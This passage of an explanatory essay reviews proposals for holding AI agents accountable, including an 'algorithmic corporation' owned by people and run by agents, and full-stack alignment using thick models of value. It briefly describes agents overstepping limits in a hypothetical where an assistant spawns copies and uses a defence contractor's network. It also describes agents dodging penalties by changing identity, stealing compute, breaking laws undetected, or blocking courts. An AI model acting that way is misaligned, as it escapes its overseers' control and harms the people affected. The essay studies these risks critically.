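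The experiment also kept the most important assumptions that human institutions rely on. The agents' task was to make profit, so a fine directly reduced what they were pursuing. No firm could enter or leave the market, so neither firm could escape a suspension by closing and returning under another name. Outside a simulation, somebody has to make sure that penalties matter to the agents and that agents can't escape them by changing identity. The paper lists the narrow setting as a limitation and proposes testing larger markets and agents that deliberately look for loopholes.

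### A company that AI agents run

Arbel and colleagues propose using company law to give AI agents a lasting identity and something to lose. They imagine a household that asks its AI assistant to speed up the internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to owning the one that approved the connection.

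Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. An agent could act for it only with a digital key, and the agent in charge could give others limited powers, such as permission to spend up to $100. Banks and other businesses would check these powers against a public register that also named the owners. A court could then hold the A-corp responsible for whatever anyone did with its keys, without working out which copy had done it.

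Arbel and colleagues expect the agents to sort themselves into groups that share a goal. Any agent with a long-term goal needs money and computing power, and the A-corp would hold both. An agent in charge would therefore share control only with agents it expected to pursue the same goal. If it chose badly, those agents would waste the money, the A-corp would fail, and better-run ones would replace it. Courts wouldn't need to know any agent's goals, because taking the A-corp's assets would hurt all the agents that depended on it.

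Nobody has yet shown that A-corps would work like this. The technology for the keys and register already exists, and Wyoming and Tennessee recognise some organisations governed by software. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal incentives. The simulation supports the claim that models can take penalties into account, but it doesn't test whether agents would organise themselves as expected.

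The proposal handles the problem of stable identity better than fining a model does. Releasing "Model A.1" would not help an A-corp that had lost its property, since the new version would start with nothing. The proposal also removes one weakness of ordinary companies, whose managers can collect bonuses and leave before the company is fined, because an AI manager could not legally take any money with it. But this works only if agents can't do business outside the system. Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough people to join voluntarily, so they want laws that require agents to register and businesses to check that they have.

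Having something to lose doesn't require fear. It is enough that an agent can work out that it will achieve less without resources. However, the threat is weak in several situations:

- An agent that needs only one more action to reach its goal has little use for next year's budget.
- An agent that can steal computing power, or get it from someone who doesn't check, doesn't depend on the A-corp.
- An A-corp with few assets has little for a court to take.

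The last of these could easily happen by design. If the bank put its pricing agent into an A-corp with $50,000, and the agent did $1 million of damage to borrowers, the owners would normally lose only the $50,000. Arbel and colleagues answer that courts can already make owners pay if those owners deliberately underfund a company or use it to hide fraud, and that the law could remove the limit on owners' liability if necessary. The owners might also withdraw the profits regularly, which would give the agents less reason to protect the A-corp.

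Competition between A-corps would favour those whose agents work towards the same goals, but those goals may be bad for everyone else. A well-organised A-corp that breaks the law without getting caught will do better than an honest one. Arbel and colleagues argue that A-corps with a stake in the legal order would help to defend it against a dangerous AI, and that governments could tax A-corps if they grew too rich. Both arguments assume that the law can still be enforced against the largest A-corp, since the threat of losing its assets won't deter an AI system that can stop a court from seizing them.

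### Aligning AI and institutions together

Penalties do not determine what the institution should try to achieve. Edelman and colleagues' full-stack alignment programme would change AI systems and institutions at the same time so that both respond to what people value.

Edelman and colleagues blame many failures on how institutions record what people want. Markets and recommendation systems mostly record choices, and a choice made out of addiction or social pressure looks the same as one that reflects a person's values. A bank can see that a customer took out a second loan, but not whether it paid for a long-planned course or for gambling. Other systems use written principles, such as AI developers' constitutions. These are more informative, but Edelman and colleagues think they are too vague to apply reliably in new situations. An AI moderator with a rule against slurs may ban members of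 a minority for using a slur they have adopted themselves.

Edelman and colleagues recommend "thick models of value", which would record why people care about something and how it relates to their other values. If one group wants to protect free speech because it helps people find the truth, and another wants to limit harmful speech to protect people's dignity, a record of these reasons gives them more to discuss than a ranking, which shows only that they disagree. Edelman and colleagues compare their models to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence but leaves people free to choose what to say, because they don't want to decide which values people should hold.

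Lessons from institutions assume that communication takes a lot of time and effort. A bank's board can't talk to every borrower, so it looks at totals such as loans sold and payments missed, which leave out much of what borrowers care about. Similarly, laws are slow to change because consulting millions of people takes years. AI could weaken this limit, since thousands of copies of an agent could interview every applicant and summarise the answers for the board. But if the model misunderstands a certain kind of applicant, all the copies may make the same mistake.

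This programme is the least tested of the three. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as mostly theoretical, with few existing uses. The programme also gives considerable power to whoever decides which wishes count as real values, since a bank could dismiss an inconvenient complaint as a passing mood. And better information doesn't give the bank a reason to use it for the customer's benefit. A bank that understood why a family wanted a particular house could use that knowledge to charge them more.
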